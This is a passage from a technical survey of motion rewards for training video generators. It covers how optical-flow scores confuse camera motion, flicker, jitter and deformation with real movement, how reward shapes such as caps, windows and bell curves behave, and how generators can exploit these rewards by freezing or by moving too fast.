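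e_pos = average of |v_i − v_(i−1)| / (|v_i| + |v_(i−1)|).

The error for rotation, e_rot, has the same form, and the reward is

r = ½ · (1/(1 + e_pos) + 1/(1 + e_rot)).

A camera that moves and turns at constant speed has errors of 0 and earns 1. If it reverses both its movement and its rotation in every frame, both errors are 1 and the reward is ½. This is the minimum, because the difference between two vectors is never longer than their combined lengths. An and colleagues describe the reward as falling towards 0, but the narrower range of ½ to 1 does little harm because they standardize the scores within each group of rollouts.

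The reward penalizes shake but gives a smooth pan the maximum score. It may also favor faster camera movement, because each error is measured relative to speed. If the camera's speed alternates between 1 and 3 units per frame, the position error is 2/4 = 0.5. If it alternates between 9 and 11, the wobble is the same size but the error is 2/20 = 0.1. Similarly, a camera on a tripod could score poorly because small errors in its estimated position would look like jitter. A smoothness reward therefore cannot replace a correction for panning.

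In a sample clip, the untuned generator's camera path was visibly shaky, and optimizing the smoothness reward alone steadied it. Training on a flow reward could instead make shake more common if an untuned generator already produces some shaky clips, because the reward can score those clips higher than steadier ones for the same prompt.

With both rewards, dynamic degree on VBench's prompts fell from 42.37 to 39.62. An and colleagues attribute this to reduced camera jitter, which lowers optical flow. On their own 390 prompts, the score also fell, from 92.31 to 90.48 for the smaller generator and from 86.92 to 84.21 for the larger one. VideoAlign still scored the tuned models' clips higher on motion quality in 63% to 68% of comparisons. These results are consistent with shake inflating dynamic degree, but the drops are small and there is no separate measurement of object motion, which the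 geometry reward may also have reduced.

Other methods detect unsteady movement without estimating the camera's position. *EmoReward* (2026) penalizes abrupt changes in the frame's average flow vector. Kim and colleagues measure how much of the background's motion in the second half of a clip runs against its main direction in the first half. A steady pan scores 0, and a pan that returns to its starting point scores 1.

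### Why flow alone cannot separate the camera from the scene

All of these corrections rely on assumptions about the scene, and there is a mathematical reason for that. In *OrthoMotion*, Meng (2026) writes the flow at a point (x, y), measured from the center of the image, as the sum of three parts:

flow = (1/Z) · (x·T_z − f·T_x, y·T_z − f·T_y) + rotation + (1/Z) · V

Z is the distance to the point, T the camera's velocity, f the focal length and V the contribution of the object's own motion. The rotation part does not depend on distance. The parts for camera travel and object motion shrink with distance in the same way, so distance cannot be used to tell which of them caused the flow.

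Meng then proves that the split has no unique solution, even when the rotation is known and has been subtracted to leave a remaining flow r. For any camera velocity and any set of distances, some object motion V reproduces r exactly. V is r multiplied by the distance, minus the camera's contribution. In the lamppost example, a camera moving right past a still street produces the same flow as the whole street moving left past a still camera.

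The theorem allows any object motion, but in practice it is reasonable to assume that streets stay still. Excluding the subject and estimating camera motion from the background applies that assumption. This usually works when much of the picture is a rigid background, but there is little rigid structure to fit when the frame shows only water, smoke or a crowd.

Depth estimates solve the parallax problem but do not remove the need for this assumption. In the example, f·T_x is 60, so the camera's movement predicts a shift of 60/20 = 3 pixels for the background and 60/2 = 30 pixels for the lamppost. Both predictions match the measured flow, so no object motion is left over. But this result depends on accurate depth. If the estimate puts the lamppost at 2.5 meters instead of 2, the predicted shift is 24 pixels, and 6 pixels of false motion remain.

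If points are tracked in 3D over many frames and the camera's path is known, a point on the lamppost should stay at the same place in the scene, while a point on a walking person should travel. Tracks also distinguish a person who crosses the room from one who trembles on the spot, which the flow between two frames cannot do. The geometry model that An and colleagues use estimates how points move in 3D, but they use these estimates only to exclude moving regions from their geometry reward. A motion reward based on these estimates would still depend on the generated scene having consistent geometry, because the points on a wall that bends from frame to frame also move in 3D.

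### Prompts that call for camera movement

Removing all credit for camera motion would be a mistake, because many prompts ask for it. One prompt in *VGGRPO* calls for a tracking shot of a snowboarder carving through powder. In a good clip, the snowboarder stays near the middle of the frame while the mountain moves past. Subtracting the median magnitude could remove most of the credit for this clip, while fitting the camera motion to the background would correctly preserve the snowboarder's motion. In an aerial shot of an empty coast, the camera may be the only thing that should move. A reward that counts only object motion would give that clip almost no credit, and could push the generator to add boats or birds that the prompt didn't request. Similarly, a smoothness reward would penalize camera shake even when the prompt asks for handheld footage.

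Camera and object motion can each be judged against the prompt if they are measured separately. *CameraCtrl II* (2025), a generator that follows a user-supplied camera path, has separate metrics for how closely the camera keeps to that path and how much the foreground moves. The foreground metric averages RAFT flow over regions that a segmentation network marks as moving objects. As described, it does not subtract the camera's contribution to that flow, so a pan of 12 pixels still adds to the score for a person who is only waving. *Measuring 3D Spatial Geometric Consistency in Dynamic Video Generation* (2026) measures camera movement separately, using the estimated change in the camera's position and orientation. A reward could use such a measure to credit camera movement only when the prompt calls for it.

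## Jitter, texture flicker and deforming objects

Correcting for the camera does not make flow a reliable measure of movement, because a scene can also produce flow by changing its appearance. Even with a fixed camera, several faults can earn a flow reward:

- **Jitter** is a fault of position. An object trembles around one spot instead of going anywhere.
- **Flicker** is a fault of brightness or texture. In filmed video it usually means light and dark bands caused by artificial lighting, which is how *LongVQUBench* (2026) defines it. In generated video it is often local, and *World Consistency Score* (2025) includes texture details that appear and disappear on a surface.
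- **Deformation** is a fault of shape, such as a wheel that stretches or a hand that melts into a cup.

Neither Choi and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues report that a generator learned these faults from a flow reward. Most of the evidence is weaknesses measured in existing clips and penalties that designers added as a precaution. In the closest case from training, which used a different kind of reward, texture artifacts appeared when researchers trained a generator against a discriminator that judged optical flow.

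### How flicker becomes false motion

Classical flow methods assume brightness constancy, meaning that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. In one dimension, if a point at x moves by u pixels between frames t and t + 1, then

I(x + u, t + 1) = I(x, t),

where I is the brightness in gray levels from 0 to 255. Let I_x be the gradient, or the change in brightness per pixel, and I_t the change at a fixed pixel between the two frames. For small movements, the assumption becomes

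I_x·u + I_t = 0, so u = −I_t / I_x.

Suppose a wall gets brighter towards the right by 4 gray levels per pixel. If the wall slides 5 pixels to the left, every pixel brightens by 20 levels. A flicker that brightens a still wall by 20 levels changes the pixels in the same way. The equation gives u = −20/4 = −5 in both cases, so the flicker registers as 5 pixels of movement. The error is larger on faint textures. With a gradient of 1 level per pixel, the same flicker would register as 20 pixels of movement.

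The direction of the false motion depends on the sign of the brightness gradient. On a surface with light and dark stripes, brightening shifts the estimated motion left on one side of each stripe and right on the other. These vectors roughly cancel when averaged, but flow rewards usually average their lengths, which don't cancel.

RAFT matches learned features instead of solving this equation. Uniform brightening should change these features less than it changes raw brightness, so RAFT would probably report much less than 5 pixels of motion for the wall. Changes in texture are harder. If a brick pattern drifts across a wall, RAFT correctly follows the bricks although the wall hasn't moved. If the pattern melts, the best match may be a similar patch some distance away. If an object vanishes, no correct match exists, but RAFT still returns a vector for every pixel.

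*EpaCache* (2026) suggests that flicker and other caching errors can change dynamic degree, but its evidence is indirect and does not isolate flicker. It compares two caching methods, EpaCache and TeaCache, which speed up generation by reusing intermediate results, on the same 72 videos. TeaCache had the higher dynamic degree but did worse on motion smoothness, subject consistency and similarity to the uncached videos.

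### How much of the flow is artifact?

Ackermann, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *GeoFlow* that artifacts account for much of the flow in ordinary generated videos. When they trained Wan2.1-1.3B on a reward for geometric consistency, the average flow fell from 6.9 to 2.6 pixels.

Their reward has two halves with equal weight. The geometric half estimates depth and camera motion, then predicts the flow F_rig that a rigid scene would produce. It compares this with the observed flow F:

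e = |F − F_rig| / (|F| + |F_rig| + 1.5 pixels)

A second error, d, measures the relative difference between the depth carried over from the first frame and the depth estimated in the second. Each pixel scores (1 − e)(1 − d), with both errors capped at 1, and the reward is the average score minus 1. The other half uses the observed flow to warp the first frame onto the second, then compares the two images using features from DINOv2, an image-recognition network. It penalizes any patch whose features have changed, whether in the background or on a moving object.

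Ackermann and colleagues trained for 300 steps with four rollouts per prompt and evaluated 550 videos from 110 prompts. They also trained with each half alone. In the table below, MEt3R measures disagreement between aligned views, and the Sampson error measures how far matched points stray from the geometry of a rigid scene. Lower is better for both.

| Training reward | Average flow (pixels) | MEt3R | Sampson error |
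|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 6.94 | 8.21 | 5.45 |
| Geometric half | 5.76 | 6.79 | 3.83 |
| Both halves | 2.58 | 4.59 | 2.71 |
| Feature half | 1.89 | 4.28 | 2.35 |
| Both halves, different depth model | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |

The comparison of the two halves lists the untuned flow as 6.49 instead of 6.94, probably a digit swap, but the difference barely affects the pattern.

In discussing the lost flow, Ackermann and colleagues point out that untuned generators produce texture drift, background wobble and deformation, which all register as flow, and that estimators such as RAFT make more errors on such inconsistent frames. To discount artifacts, they asked Gemini 3.0 Flash, a vision-language model, to rate the motion in frames sampled from each video. They told it to give about 5 out of 10 to a still video without artifacts, less to a moving video with artifacts and more to clean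 motion. The average rating rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points in all four groups of prompts. For short prompts with moving subjects, it rose from 6.01 to 6.55.

The ratings suggest that much clean motion survived, since clean stills should average about 5. But they don't establish that all the lost flow was artifact. Suppose half of the videos contain clean motion and score 8, and the other half contain distorted motion and score 4, for an average of 6. If the distorted videos freeze, their scores rise to 5 and the average rises to 6.5, even though half of the videos have stopped moving.

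The reward also favors still videos. In a frozen video, the observed flow, the predicted flow and all feature changes are zero, so both halves of the reward are at their maximum. Training could therefore reduce real motion even in a generator without artifacts. The consistency measures can't rule this out, because they also improve when a video has less motion.

The separate runs give some reason to think that real motion was lost. Training on the geometric half alone, which targets background wobble most directly, removed only about 1.2 pixels of flow, while training on the feature half alone removed about 5. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the feature half treats rigid and moving regions alike and substantially reduces motion. They also note that the reward may remove acceptable movement, such as that of a waving tent, and describe a trade-off between rigidity and natural motion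 in the run with the different depth model. The fall from 6.9 to 2.6 pixels probably includes both artifact and real motion, in unknown proportions. The untuned model had no motion reward, so the flow from its artifacts reflects a weakness in flow as a measure rather than a learned exploit.

### Penalties for unexplained change

A designer who wants to keep a flow reward can add a penalty for changes that movement should not cause. The most common one uses the estimated flow to warp one frame onto the next and measures what is left:

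warp error = average of |W(I_t; flow) − I_(t+1)|

*World Consistency Score* uses this warp error as its flicker penalty. The penalty works best when the flow estimator does not mistake flicker for motion. In the wall example, the false flow of 5 pixels accounts for the entire 20-level change, so the warp error is 0. With the correct flow of zero, the error would be 20. Swimming texture and smooth deformation can go unpenalized even when the flow is accurate, because the flow predicts the next frame well.

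Real motion also leaves some warp error, usually small, because a moving object uncovers background that the previous frame didn't show. For example, an object 200 pixels high that moves 20 pixels uncovers 4,000 pixels, or 1% of a 480×832 frame. If these pixels are wrong by 100 levels, they add 1 level to the average error.

Jitter needs a different test because warping can follow a trembling object perfectly. *V2V-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing systems, measures smoothness by the acceleration of the flow. If an object jumps 5 pixels left and then 5 pixels right, its flow changes by 10 pixels, whereas a steadily moving object has almost no acceleration. The test has to compare the flow vectors and not just their lengths, because the length stays at 5 pixels throughout. It also penalizes legitimate changes of direction, such as those of clapping hands.

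A third penalty shifts the whole previous frame by its average flow vector and measures how much the result differs from the current frame. The shift cancels out a steady pan but not flicker or objects that move independently of the camera, so the penalty also lowers the scores of scenes with a lot of object motion.

### EmoReward's motion score

*EmoReward* combines these penalties in a motion score for training HunyuanVideo 1.5 to express emotions. It shrinks each frame to 160 pixels on the shorter side and computes the flow. Here m_t is the average length of the flow vectors in a frame and g_t is the average vector. Each of the four parts turns an error x into a score of exp(−x/σ), which is 1 when there is no error:

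| Part | Error x, averaged over the video | σ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flow | Change in m_t between frames | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Steady camera | Second difference of g_t, or how abruptly its rate of change varies | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Warp error | Difference after warping by the full flow | 0.085 | 0.24 |
| Flicker | Difference after shifting by g_t | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The weighted sum r is then combined with a term for the amount of motion:

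motion score = 0.82·r + 0.18·(1 − |E − a|), with E = 1 − exp(−m/1.5)

Here m is the average flow over the video, and a is the target arousal level for the prompt's emotion, from 0 to 1. The target is low for restrained sadness and high for excitement.

The score strongly penalizes uniform flicker. If brightness changes by 20 levels between frames, or 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1, the warp part drops to about 0.40 and the flicker part to 0.49, provided the flow estimate stays correct. Together they lower the motion score by about 0.19, which is more than the activity term's maximum contribution of 0.18. The score also penalizes camera shake. If the whole frame moves half a pixel back and forth, the video loses almost all credit for camera steadiness.

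Videos with smaller faults can still score well. If an object that fills 1% of the frame jumps 5 pixels back and forth, m_t stays constant and the camera part drops only to about 0.74. A face that stretches smoothly may barely lower the score, because none of the four parts measures shape.

The larger problem is that a frozen video scores 1 on all four parts. With an arousal target of 0.8, its motion score is 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.856. A moving video that matches the target exactly but has small errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.04 in the four parts scores only about 0.82 (the weighted sum of its parts is about 0.78). *EmoReward* gives the motion score less weight when the flow barely varies, but only 18% less for a fully frozen video, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

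This score is one of seven in the emotion reward, which is averaged with a general video reward from VideoAlign during training, so the other parts may offset its preference for stillness. VideoAlign's motion quality score was −0.313 after training with VideoAlign alone and 0.075 with a mixture that included the motion score, but a mixture with semantic emotion cues had already reached −0.014. Text alignment fell from −0.797 to −1.024 with the motion mixture. The weights and training schedules also differed between the runs, and the comparison includes no measure of how much the videos moved. It therefore doesn't show that the motion score caused the gain or kept the videos moving.

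### Testing for changes of shape

Detecting deformation requires some expectation of how an object should move. Stream4D, a reward for generated video, includes factors for smoothness and rigidity. In *Illusion or Integrity?*, Xue, Fei and colleagues (2026) propose a rigidity measure for evaluation. They divide each moving object into a grid, take the median flow in each cell, and fit a single affine transformation to these medians. An affine transformation can shift, rotate, scale and shear the object. The deformation score is the average squared difference between the fitted and observed motion.

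An affine transformation should fit the motion of a car driving across the frame well, and fit poorly when the car's front and back bend in different directions. But a car that steadily becomes twice as long fits perfectly and gets a deformation score of 0. The cell medians can also hide fine texture flicker. A walking person may score badly because the arms and legs move in different directions, so using the measure as a training penalty could discourage motion that many prompts request.

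*Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (2025) instead uses a model called TRAJAN, which learns what normal motion looks like from the paths of points over many frames. TRAJAN was more sensitive than the alternatives to elastic distortions added to real videos. When videos were ranked by closeness to a real video, two standard video models placed a generated video with incorrect motion 38th and 74th out of 2,364, while TRAJAN placed it 1,655th. These results cover only measurement on existing videos, and a generator trained with TRAJAN as a reward might still find motion that TRAJAN scores incorrectly.

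### VBench's flickering and smoothness scores

Papers on motion rewards often cite two VBench scores as evidence that quality did not suffer. The temporal flickering score is

100 × (255 − average pixel change between successive frames) / 255.

In *VBench*'s examples, a video with mild flicker scores 99.68 and one with serious flicker scores 96.01, which correspond to average changes of about 0.8 and 10 gray levels. A frozen video scores 100. If the wall from the earlier example fills the frame and slides 5 pixels per frame, every pixel changes by 20 levels and the score is 92.2, so clean motion can score worse than serious flicker.

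VBench scores flicker only in static scenes. It justifies this with human judgments of four generators, whose flicker rankings were almost the same for still and moving scenes. This supports using the score to compare ordinary generators. The evidence is less reassuring for generators trained on a motion reward, which could learn to keep still scenes clean while letting textures shimmer whenever something moves. *V2V-Bench* instead masks regions with fast natural motion, so it doesn't measure flicker on those moving surfaces. If a mask relied on optical flow, strong flicker could also be mistaken for motion and masked.

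To measure motion smoothness, VBench removes every second frame, has a frame-interpolation model fill the gaps, and compares the results with the removed frames. A frozen video again scores close to 100. Fast or complicated motion lowers the score because the interpolation model has to bridge larger gaps and assumes simple paths. For this reason, *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), which uses a different smoothness score based on image quality, tolerates larger fluctuations in videos with more motion. If such a rule were used as a reward, a generator could avoid some penalties for jitter by adding motion.

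The interpolation test catches an object that jumps back and forth on every frame, but it can miss a slightly slower wobble. If an object's positions are 0, 5, 10, 5, 0 and so on, the test keeps 0, 10 and 0. The interpolation model then correctly places the object at 5 in between, so the wobble passes as smooth. *Orbia* (2026), a benchmark that still uses both scores, tests only one group of three frames in every eight, so it would miss a fault elsewhere.

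Texture faults may also barely change the smoothness score. *Golden Anchor for Video Generation* (2026) reports that a reward-based method produced sharper grass and fabric, but with edges that were slightly inconsistent from frame to frame. Motion smoothness fell by only 0.13% to 0.86% on four generators. The paper does not establish that the textures caused the drop, but it suggests adding a reward that penalizes flicker.

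Stutter is another fault that these averages can hide. In many generators, one latent frame decodes into four video frames, and *HorizonFlow* (2026) points out that VBench does not measure how motion is spread across them. Suppose a large object moves 4 pixels in every frame of a 16-frame-per-second video at 480×832 pixels. VBench's dynamic degree compares every second frame, so it measures 8 pixels of motion, which is below its threshold of 11.25, and counts the video as still. If the object stays still for three frames and jumps 16 pixels in the fourth, half of the comparisons exceed the threshold and the video counts as moving. *HorizonFlow* detects this stutter by measuring the strength of the four-frame pattern relative to the average motion, so evenly spread movement scores 0 at any speed.

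## Implausible speed, and rewards that aim for a set amount of motion

An object can keep its shape, move smoothly and still move too fast. If a reward always rises with flow, the fastest clip for any prompt scores highest. Suppose four clips of a snail crossing a leaf have average flows of 1, 1, 2 and 12 pixels. With flow as the reward, their advantages are about −0.65, −0.65, −0.43 and +1.73, so training strongly reinforces the fastest clip and discourages the other three. Correcting for camera movement or flicker doesn't help, because the snail itself is moving.

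### Caps, windows and bell curves

Designers avoid implausible speed by limiting how much motion the reward encourages. Choi and colleagues used a capped reward for Wan2.1, which stops rising at a threshold, and a window for SkyReels-I2V, which falls back to zero at high speeds. *Stream4D* (Ban, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a bell curve centered on a target amount of motion.

The window applies to m_fg, the flow of the fastest pixels after subtracting the frame's median:

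R = clip((m_fg − 3)/2, 0, 1) · clip((8 − m_fg)/3, 0, 1)

Here clip(x, 0, 1) replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. At 4 pixels the reward is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, at 5 pixels it is 1, at 6.5 pixels it is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and at 9 pixels it is 0. The table compares this window with the other shapes, with the cap and the peak of the bell curve also set at 5 pixels. The bell curve has the same relative width as in *Stream4D*.

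| Flow (pixels) | Always rising | Cap | Window | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.5 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The cap does not penalize excess speed and may still create some incentive for it. Choi and colleagues cap each of the eight frame pairs separately, so speeding up a clip can raise its reward until the slowest pair reaches the threshold.

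The window penalizes excess speed, but it scores a frozen clip and a clip at 2 pixels both 0. Like a yes-or-no score, it may therefore give no signal once motion has collapsed. The bell curve avoids this because a little motion always scores better than none.

The window also has a loophole, because it applies to the average over the eight pairs. If an object stands still in four pairs and moves 10 pixels in each of the other four, the average is 5 and the clip earns the full reward.

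### The window on SkyReels

A window can penalize scenes that should be fast. SkyReels clips in the main experiment are 640 pixels wide and 53 frames long, so a car that crosses the whole frame during the clip moves about 12 pixels per frame. If the car fills at least 5% of the picture and the background is still, the clip earns 0, the same as a clip of a parked car. This follows from the formula, but Choi and colleagues don't report seeing it in training.

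They trained SkyReels with the window at 400×640 pixels and again at the model's native resolution:

| Dynamic degree | 400×640 | 544×960 |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no guidance | 64.63 | 54.10 |
| Untuned, with guidance | 47.97 | 38.62 |
| Tuned, no guidance | 72.36 | 49.19 |

Guidance reduces motion in SkyReels, whereas it increased motion in Wan2.1, so the size of the tuned model's gain depends heavily on whether the baseline is guided. At the lower resolution, the tuned model leads the guided model by 24 points, or more than five standard errors, but its small lead over the unguided model could be chance. At native resolution, it still beats the guided model but is 5 points below the unguided one.

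The pixel thresholds may explain part of the difference. VBench compares every second frame of these clips, so an object moving steadily at the window's peak of 5 pixels per frame moves 10 pixels between compared frames. That exceeds VBench's threshold of 9.4 pixels at the lower resolution but not the 12.75 pixels at native resolution. To pass at native resolution, the object would have to move about 6.4 pixels per frame, which earns only 0.54 from the window. For the native-resolution run, Choi and colleagues mention new reward weights and scaling but no new thresholds. If they kept the old ones, the reward peaked at a speed too slow to pass the benchmark. The other changes could also have reduced the motion.

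### Why static 3D rewards freeze objects

Stream4D introduced its bell curve because rewards for 3D consistency can also stop objects from moving. *VideoGPA* (Du, Ye et al., 2026) scores a clip by rebuilding its scene. A geometry model estimates depth and camera position for ten frames. The method then places all their pixels in one cloud of colored 3D points, renders the cloud from each camera position, and compares the resulting images with the original frames.

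This works well when a camera moves through an empty room. But if a person walks across the room, the cloud contains ten copies of the person, and the drawings show copies that aren't in the original frames. If the person stands still, the copies coincide and the error nearly vanishes. A still clip therefore scores higher than an equally well-made clip with motion.

Du and colleagues discarded static clips before pairing better and worse clips for training. Their tuned models beat the untuned ones on VideoAlign's motion-quality score in 54% to 67% of comparisons, but that score doesn't measure the amount of motion. Wang's *World-R1* also compares a video with a re-rendered 3D reconstruction, and uses a training schedule designed to protect dynamic scenes.

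Ban and colleagues tested both rewards on generators that produce video block by block. Freezing is a particular risk for these generators because each new block continues from the previous ones and can carry a still scene forward. No versions of VideoGPA or World-R1 existed for such generators, so they reproduced both with their own training code, which may not fully preserve the original safeguards.

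### Stream4D's motion term

Stream4D replaces the static reconstruction with one whose parts can move. A pretrained model represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs and estimates how they move in 3D. The reconstruction reward measures how closely frames rendered from the blobs resemble the originals. Coherent motion no longer counts as an error, but slower clips are still slightly easier to reconstruct. In clips from the untuned Self-Forcing generator, reconstruction quality had a rank correlation of −0.27 with the amount of motion.

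Ban and colleagues therefore add a motion term with three factors:

R_mot = g(m) · smooth · rigid

Let v_t be the 3D velocity at each pixel between successive sampled frames. The amount of motion, m, is the average speed of the fastest 20% of pixels over the whole clip, with more weight on pixels where reconstruction confidence is higher. The other averages below cover the same pixels.

- **Amount:** g(m) = exp(−(m − 0.020)² / (2 · 0.010²)). The target of 0.020 is the median m of clips from the untuned model, in the reconstruction's own units.
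- **Smoothness:** smooth = exp(−average of |v_(t+1) − v_t| / (m + 0.0001)). This falls when velocities change abruptly.
- **Rigidity:** rigid = exp(−200 · (average of |∇_x v_t| + average of |∇_y v_t|)). The gradients are differences in velocity between horizontal and vertical neighbors, so tearing or melting lowers the score.

The factors multiply, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. An object moving steadily and rigidly at the target speed scores 1. A frozen clip is perfectly smooth and rigid but scores only 0.14, because g(0) is 0.14. An object moving at twice the target speed scores at most 0.14. An object that moves at the target speed but reverses direction in every sampled frame also scores at most 0.14, because its smoothness factor falls to that value.

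The rigidity factor isn't normalized by speed, so it favors slow motion. If neighboring velocities differ by 0.001 in each direction, the factor is 0.67. The same movement at double speed doubles the differences and lowers the factor to 0.45. Small objects also have to move faster than large ones to reach the target. If a bird fills 5% of the frame and nothing else moves, it makes up only a quarter of the fastest 20% of pixels, so it has to fly at four times the target speed for m to reach 0.020.

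The total reward is a weighted sum of the reconstruction score, the motion term and an appearance score from HPSv2, an image-preference model. Ban and colleagues standardize each component before weighting it, and use the same motion target for all three generators.

### Results on three generators

Ban and colleagues tested on 500 prompts chosen for their motion. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model, compared each tuned clip with the untuned generator's clip for the same prompt. For the motion score in the table, a clip received 1 if it preserved the object motion, 0.5 if it reduced it and 0 if it mostly lost it. In a separate consistency comparison, a tuned clip could win only if it kept the motion and was more consistent. The table also shows how often the tuned clips won on VideoAlign's overall score.

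| Generator | Reward | Motion kept | Consistency wins (%) | VideoAlign wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Forcing, 5 s | World-R1 | 0.832 | 75.9 | 61.8 |
| | VideoGPA | 0.737 | 60.9 | 48.0 |
| | Stream4D | 0.833 | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| Causal-Forcing, 5 s | World-R1 | 0.676 | 69.1 | 74.8 |
| | VideoGPA | 0.706 | 60.4 | 66.3 |
| | Stream4D | 0.765 | 73.9 | 76.0 |
| LongLive, 10 s | World-R1 | 0.498 | 54.0 | 78.2 |
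| | VideoGPA | 0.306 | 32.9 | 57.9 |
| | Stream4D | 0.706 | 74.2 | 84.4 |

The loss of motion under the static rewards is an exploit observed in training, and is clearest in the longer LongLive clips. On 500 randomly chosen prompts, a standard version of VideoGPA kept even less motion in those clips, scoring 0.136. But static rewards don't always suppress motion. On Self-Forcing, World-R1 kept as much motion as Stream4D, and in repeated runs the judge rated motion as fully preserved in slightly more of World-R1's clips.

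Human raters also compared LongLive clips for 50 prompts. They found Stream4D's motion more natural than World-R1's in 72% of comparisons and more natural than VideoGPA's in 87%. Against the untuned generator, Stream4D won only 43% of comparisons on motion and 60% overall. With 50 comparisons, neither figure differs clearly from 50%. Gemini, the automatic judge, chose Stream4D's motion over the untuned generator's on 63% of the same prompts, compared with 43% for people. Stream4D preserved motion much better than the static rewards did, but there is no good evidence that people preferred its motion to the untuned generator's.

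### Does the bell curve matter?

To test the shape of the motion term, Ban and colleagues replaced g(m) with m, so the reward rose with the amount of motion. They also removed or recombined the factors. Each cell below gives the motion score, followed by the percentage of VideoAlign wins.

| Motion term | Self-Forcing | Causal-Forcing | LongLive |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(m) · smooth · rigid | 0.833 / 66.2 | 0.765 / 76.0 | 0.706 / 84.4 |
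| m · smooth · rigid | 0.923 / 46.0 | 0.578 / 68.8 | 0.884 / 60.6 |
| g(m) only | 0.795 / 64.0 | 0.619 / 68.2 | 0.978 / 50.2 |
| g(m) + smooth + rigid | 0.750 / 65.6 | 0.525 / 68.0 | 0.995 / 38.0 |
| smooth · rigid | 0.406 / 74.6 | 0.396 / 71.0 | 0.699 / 79.2 |
| none | 0.341 / 59.2 | 0.453 / 63.4 | 0.416 / 74.4 |

Ban and colleagues conclude that the linear term drives motion too far on Self-Forcing and LongLive. With it, both generators kept more motion but won far fewer VideoAlign comparisons. Those losses alone would be weak evidence, because VideoAlign can score clips higher for having less motion. On Self-Forcing, the version with only smoothness and rigidity got the highest VideoAlign score, even though it lost much of its motion. But consistency wins, which a frozen clip cannot earn, also fell from 82.2% to 71.2% on Self-Forcing and from 74.2% to 58.6% on LongLive.

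This is the closest thing to training evidence for the racing snail, but it doesn't show that objects moved implausibly fast. The motion score is capped at 1 once motion is preserved, and the ablation reports no speeds. The clips could instead have contained more incoherent motion. On Causal-Forcing, the linear term kept less motion than the bell curve, perhaps because the motion term had only half the weight there.

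The linear version is also only a weak test of a reward that always rises with speed, because the rigidity factor still limits speed. If neighboring velocities always differ by 5% of the speed in each direction, m · rigid peaks at a speed of 1/(400 × 0.05) = 0.05, two and a half times Stream4D's target. A reward without this factor could push speed much higher.

The other rows show why the amount and quality of motion need to be rewarded together. With only smoothness and rigidity rewarded, a nearly still clip easily scores well, and two of the three generators lost most of their gain in motion over the version with no motion term. Adding the factors has a similar weakness. A frozen clip earns 0.14 + 1 + 1 = 2.14, almost as much as the 2.2 earned by a clip at the target speed with smoothness and rigidity of 0.6 each. Multiplying the factors gives these clips scores of 0.14 and 0.36.

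The choice of target strongly affected Self-Forcing. Halving the target to 0.010 lowered the motion score from 0.833 to 0.522. Raising it to 0.030 increased the score to 0.916, but VideoAlign wins fell to 53.2% and consistency wins to 74.4%.

### Comparing flow with a known right answer

A target for the amount of motion leaves open what should move and where. Li, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *PISA Experiments*, avoid this by studying a task with a known answer. Given a picture of an object in midair, the generator has to show it falling. They first fine-tuned the open model Open-Sora on 5,000 simulated drops, then backpropagated this reward:

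R = −|V_gen − V_ref|

V_gen is the RAFT flow of the generated video, and V_ref is the RAFT flow of the simulated one. The reward drops if an object freezes or falls too fast. Camera shake and pans also lower the reward, because the simulated camera doesn't move.

| | Path error, real videos | Overlap, real videos | Path error, new simulated objects | Overlap, new simulated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
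| Fine-tuned only | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.129 |
| With flow reward | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.071 |

The flow reward brought the objects' paths closer to the correct ones, but in simulation their outlines overlapped much less with the correct outlines. Li and colleagues attribute the differences between their rewards to what each one targets, and a reward based on outlines did improve the overlap. The flow reward may also have favored videos in which objects shrink or fade. An object on the wrong path adds two errors, one for motion where there should be none and one for missing motion on the correct path, while a vanished object adds only the second. Nobody has tested this explanation, so the drop in overlap is a measured side effect but not a confirmed exploit.

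Wan, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *MotionEdit*, apply the same idea to image editing, for instance when a user asks for a person in a photo to turn around. They measure the flow from the original image to the edited one and compare it with the flow to a correct target image. The reward falls with a weighted sum of three errors:

- **Magnitude (weight 0.7)** averages |V_edit − V_ref|^0.4 over all pixels, with flow measured as a fraction of the image diagonal. Despite its name, it also responds to direction.
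- **Direction (0.2)** averages ½(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two flow vectors. Pixels that should move further count more.
- **Too little motion (0.1)** applies when the edit's average flow is less than half the target's plus a small margin.

The exponent of 0.4 keeps a few large errors from dominating, but it also means that failing to move an object can add little error. Suppose an object that fills 5% of the image should move by 10% of the diagonal but stays put. The magnitude error is 0.05 × 0.1^0.4, or about 0.02. If the object moves correctly but the whole image drifts sideways by 0.1% of the diagonal, the error is 0.001^0.4, or about 0.063. An editor could therefore get a lower error by ignoring the instruction than by following it with a slight drift. The third term is useful because the direction term offers only limited protection, since a still edit has a direction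 error of ½ and one that moves the wrong way can have an error of 1.

The motion reward wasn't enough on its own, even with a correct answer to compare against. When Wan and colleagues trained the editor FLUX.1 Kontext on it alone, the average quality rating from a vision-language model fell from 3.84 to 3.60 out of 5. Training on an equal mix of the motion reward and a reward from another vision-language model raised the rating to 4.25, slightly above the 4.20 from that other reward alone. A second editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, was rated 4.65 before training, 4.60 with the motion reward alone and 4.72 with both.

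Both methods need a reference that starts from the same picture. Simulation can supply one for falling objects, and *MotionEdit* takes pairs of frames from generated videos. A text prompt such as "a man walks across a room" usually has no reference, and the man could correctly walk left or right.

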